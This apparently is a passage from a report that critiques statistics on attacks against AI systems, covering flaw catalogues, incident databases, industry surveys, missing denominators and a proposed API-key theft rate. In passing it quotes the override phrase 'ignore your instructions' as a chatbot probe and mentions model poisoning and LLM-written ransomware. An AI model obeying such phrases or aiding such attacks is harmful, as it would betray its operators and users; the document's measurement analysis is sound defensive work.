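Investigators can also see AI-enabled crime where there was none. INTERPOL lists PromptLock, a program that uses a language model to write its own malicious code, among the emerging types of ransomware, but Sophos notes that PromptLock was most likely an academic proof of concept.

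### Counting flaws instead of attacks

The longest consistent series on attacks against AI systems counts software flaws that affect AI, not the attacks themselves. It comes from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, which belongs to the security company Trend Micro. They filtered 330,239 flaws from the public catalogue by keyword, then had a language model check the results.

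| Year | AI flaws | All flaws | AI share | Growth in AI flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 194 | 19,776 | 0.98% | −3% |
| 2021 | 539 | 22,304 | 2.42% | 178% |
| 2022 | 569 | 26,491 | 2.15% | 6% |
| 2023 | 692 | 29,357 | 2.36% | 22% |
| 2024 | 1,583 | 40,844 | 3.87% | 129% |
| 2025 | 2,130 | 48,164 | 4.42% | 35% |

Unlike most of the others, this series has comparable earlier figures. AI flaws grew about twice as fast as flaws in general in 2025. But figures from Girnus and colleagues show that growth in AI flaws slowed sharply, from 129% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, although the researchers call the trend a "sustained acceleration".

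A published flaw is a weakness that somebody found and reported, often so that the maker could fix it. The number of published flaws therefore depends on how hard people look. It nearly tripled in 2021 because Google audited TensorFlow, its toolkit for building AI. A well-known hacking contest added a category for AI infrastructure in 2025, and new categories usually lead researchers to find more flaws, so Girnus and colleagues expect another increase. They also take the growing number of flaws in AI applications as a sign that attackers are following AI into everyday use, but their data can't show this. Attackers may never exploit a published flaw, and they can use a leaked key to get in without one.

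The classification is also broad. About half of the AI flaws since 2018 are in graphics processors and related hardware or software, such as Nvidia's drivers, which also run on computers not used for AI. The classification also includes 102 flaws in MCP servers, with 95 in 2025 and none in 2024. The other seven would then date from 2023 or earlier, before MCP existed, so the classification probably contains mistakes.

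### Five hundred attacks or 42

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 500 attacks on AI models from a 2025 paper by Olutimehin and colleagues. That paper used a dataset attributed to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI that the American research organisation MITRE maintains. Krawczyk and colleagues don't say what period the count covers or what counted as an attack.

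The figure of 500 records is hard to reconcile with the size of ATLAS. Trend Micro wrote that the catalogue had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 as of November 2025. The 500 records may include things other than real incidents, such as possible methods of attack. Not all the case studies are crimes, either. Trend Micro's contribution describes how a supply-chain attack *could* poison a model during development.

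The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports as of March 2026, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. But it includes any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, so its total is not a count of attacks. Counting reports instead of incidents would give a figure about four times as high, which would rise whenever newspapers covered an incident more heavily.

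A smaller collection called AVID shows a fall instead, with five reports from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. These counts are weak evidence that attacks on AI are declining, because AVID depends on what people choose to submit and not every report describes an attack. One from 2025 is about a model that judged a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on which country the sentence named.

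Collections of attacks can also grow without any increase in crime. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025) draws 12 of its entries from the AI Incident Database and 55 from academic papers. A collection like this will get longer if researchers publish more attacks, even if nobody uses them outside a laboratory.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, doesn't maintain a database of AI vulnerabilities, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. It does publish threat reports, and Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026) presents the latest, from November, as a warning about the speed and scale of attacks. That warning mainly concerns AI as a tool rather than as a target. Criminals can also exploit flaws sooner without carrying out more attacks.

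### When almost every company says yes

Surveys can reach victims who never appear in a public collection. SecureWorld's *How Real Is the Threat of Adversarial AI to Cybersecurity?* cites a 2024 survey in which 77% of organisations said they had suffered an AI-related security breach in the past year. It also says that only about a third of companies had installed dedicated AI security tools, so it is unclear how companies without them knew whether they had been breached.

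A survey finding that 99% of firms had experienced attacks on their AI would not show that the problem had grown from the 77% that reported breaches, because a breach is an attack that succeeded. An "attack" could be a customer typing "ignore your instructions" into a chatbot for fun. The honeypot studies found that automated scanners test almost any server they can reach, so a firm with a public AI service could answer yes without having lost anything.

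A result of 99% also leaves almost no room to measure a later rise. If attacks hit firms at random and the average firm suffers *m* a year, the share of firms with at least one is

share = 1 − e^(−m)

so 99% corresponds to about 4.6 attacks per firm. If attacks tripled to 13.8 per firm, the share would be 99.9999%, and a survey of 1,000 firms would barely detect the difference. If attacks halved, 90% of firms would still say yes. Real attacks are not spread so evenly, but any yes-or-no question has this problem once nearly everyone answers yes. It would be more useful to ask the same firms each year how many times an outsider had used their AI without permission and what it had cost them.

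IBM's yearly study of data breaches at least allows comparison over time. Infosecurity Magazine reported in July 2026 that the average cost of a breach had risen to $5 million. But that average leaves out every organisation that avoided a breach, so it could rise while breaches became rarer. It also covers data breaches in general, which need not involve AI.

### More attacks on many more systems

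Even a perfect count of attacks would leave out how many AI systems there were to attack. For that we need

rate = attacks ÷ systems exposed

where "exposed" means that an attacker could try to reach them. The following example uses invented numbers and two kinds of system, and assumes that no system suffers more than one attack a year.

| | Year 1 attacks | Year 1 systems | Year 1 rate | Year 2 attacks | Year 2 systems | Year 2 rate |
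|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateways that hold keys | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 200 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Simple chatbots | 50 | 9,000 | 0.56% | 100 | 58,000 | 0.17% |
| All | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 300 | 60,000 | 0.5% |

Attacks tripled, but the average system was only half as likely to suffer one, so a headline could accurately report either a rise or a fall. The total matters more to the police, who have 300 cases to investigate instead of 100, while the rate matters more to someone deciding whether to install a chatbot. The overall rate would mislead the owner of a gateway, because the risk to gateways doubled while the addition of many low-risk chatbots pulled the average down.

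None of the sources above gives the number of AI systems exposed. Girnus and colleagues divide the number of AI flaws by the number of all flaws in the catalogue. This compares AI with other software, but it doesn't show whether a typical AI system has become more dangerous to run, because AI's share of flaws should grow if its share of the world's software does.

A missing denominator can also distort comparisons between places. TrendAI detected 92% of its African ransomware cases in South Africa, and INTERPOL calls Southern Africa the continent's most heavily targeted region. INTERPOL may be right, but the 92% could partly reflect where TrendAI has customers, and a reader can't tell how much without knowing how many computers in each country run its software.

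### Thefts recorded as something else

An attack on an AI system enters the statistics only if somebody notices it, reports it and describes it as an attack on AI. The number recorded is therefore

recorded = attacks × share noticed × share reported × share labelled

Suppose that thieves misuse 1,000 API keys in a year. The owners notice 60% of the thefts and report 20% of those, and officials label 10% of the reports as attacks on AI. The official count is then

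1,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 12

If officials label 30% the next year and nothing else changes, the count rises to 36. These invented numbers illustrate a real labelling problem. A cloud provider may record a theft of model access as ordinary account fraud, especially if the thief also rented computers with the same credential. Any figure based on customers' bills would have excluded METR's free credits.

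The rise is hard to measure because reporting has changed during the years when attacks are supposed to have increased. Under-reporting at a constant rate wouldn't hide the trend, since a fixed share of a growing number also grows. Sysdig named LLMjacking in May 2024. That September, MITRE (2024) launched a website where organisations can share AI incidents with the sensitive details removed. The FBI added its AI section for 2025. These changes all make attacks easier to recognise or record, so the number of recorded attacks should go up for a while even if criminals behave as before.

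Much of the remaining evidence comes from security companies. They have an interest in alarming customers, but they also have data that nobody else has, and they don't always exaggerate. Sophos describes evidence of entirely new types of attack as limited, and cites another security company, GuidePoint, which thinks people have overstated the danger of fully autonomous ransomware.

A subtler bias would remain even if every company were honest, because security companies detect only what their products look for on their customers' machines. When a company signs up more customers or adds a detector for stolen AI keys, it will find more attacks. INTERPOL checked its survey against data from private partners, including Fortinet and TrendAI, and says this eliminated reporting bias. It can't have eliminated all of it, because those partners see only part of the continent and have biases of their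 own.

### The figure that would help most

The most informative single measure would be the share of paid API keys that someone used without the owner's permission during the year:

theft rate = keys used without permission ÷ keys in use

This measure would cover the crime with the clearest financial losses, and the large AI and cloud providers could calculate it the same way every year from their own records.

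If providers counted only the API key thefts they already knew about, better detection would look like more crime. A provider could avoid this by picking 10,000 active keys at random each year, examining how they had been used and asking the owners about anything unusual. If 30 turned out to be stolen, the estimated rate would be 0.3%, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. The sample would clearly show a doubling to 0.6% the next year.

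The sample would still miss thefts that look like the owner's normal use. Investigators would also need to protect customers' privacy, though they could often start with times, locations and spending, without reading prompts. No provider will want to be the only one that publishes an embarrassing number, so an outside auditor should collect the results and release them together.

The theft rate also depends on what counts as a key. If companies start giving every program its own key, the number of keys will multiply and the theft rate will fall, even if thieves take just as much. Providers should also publish the stolen share of total spending, which doesn't change when a customer splits one key into fifty.
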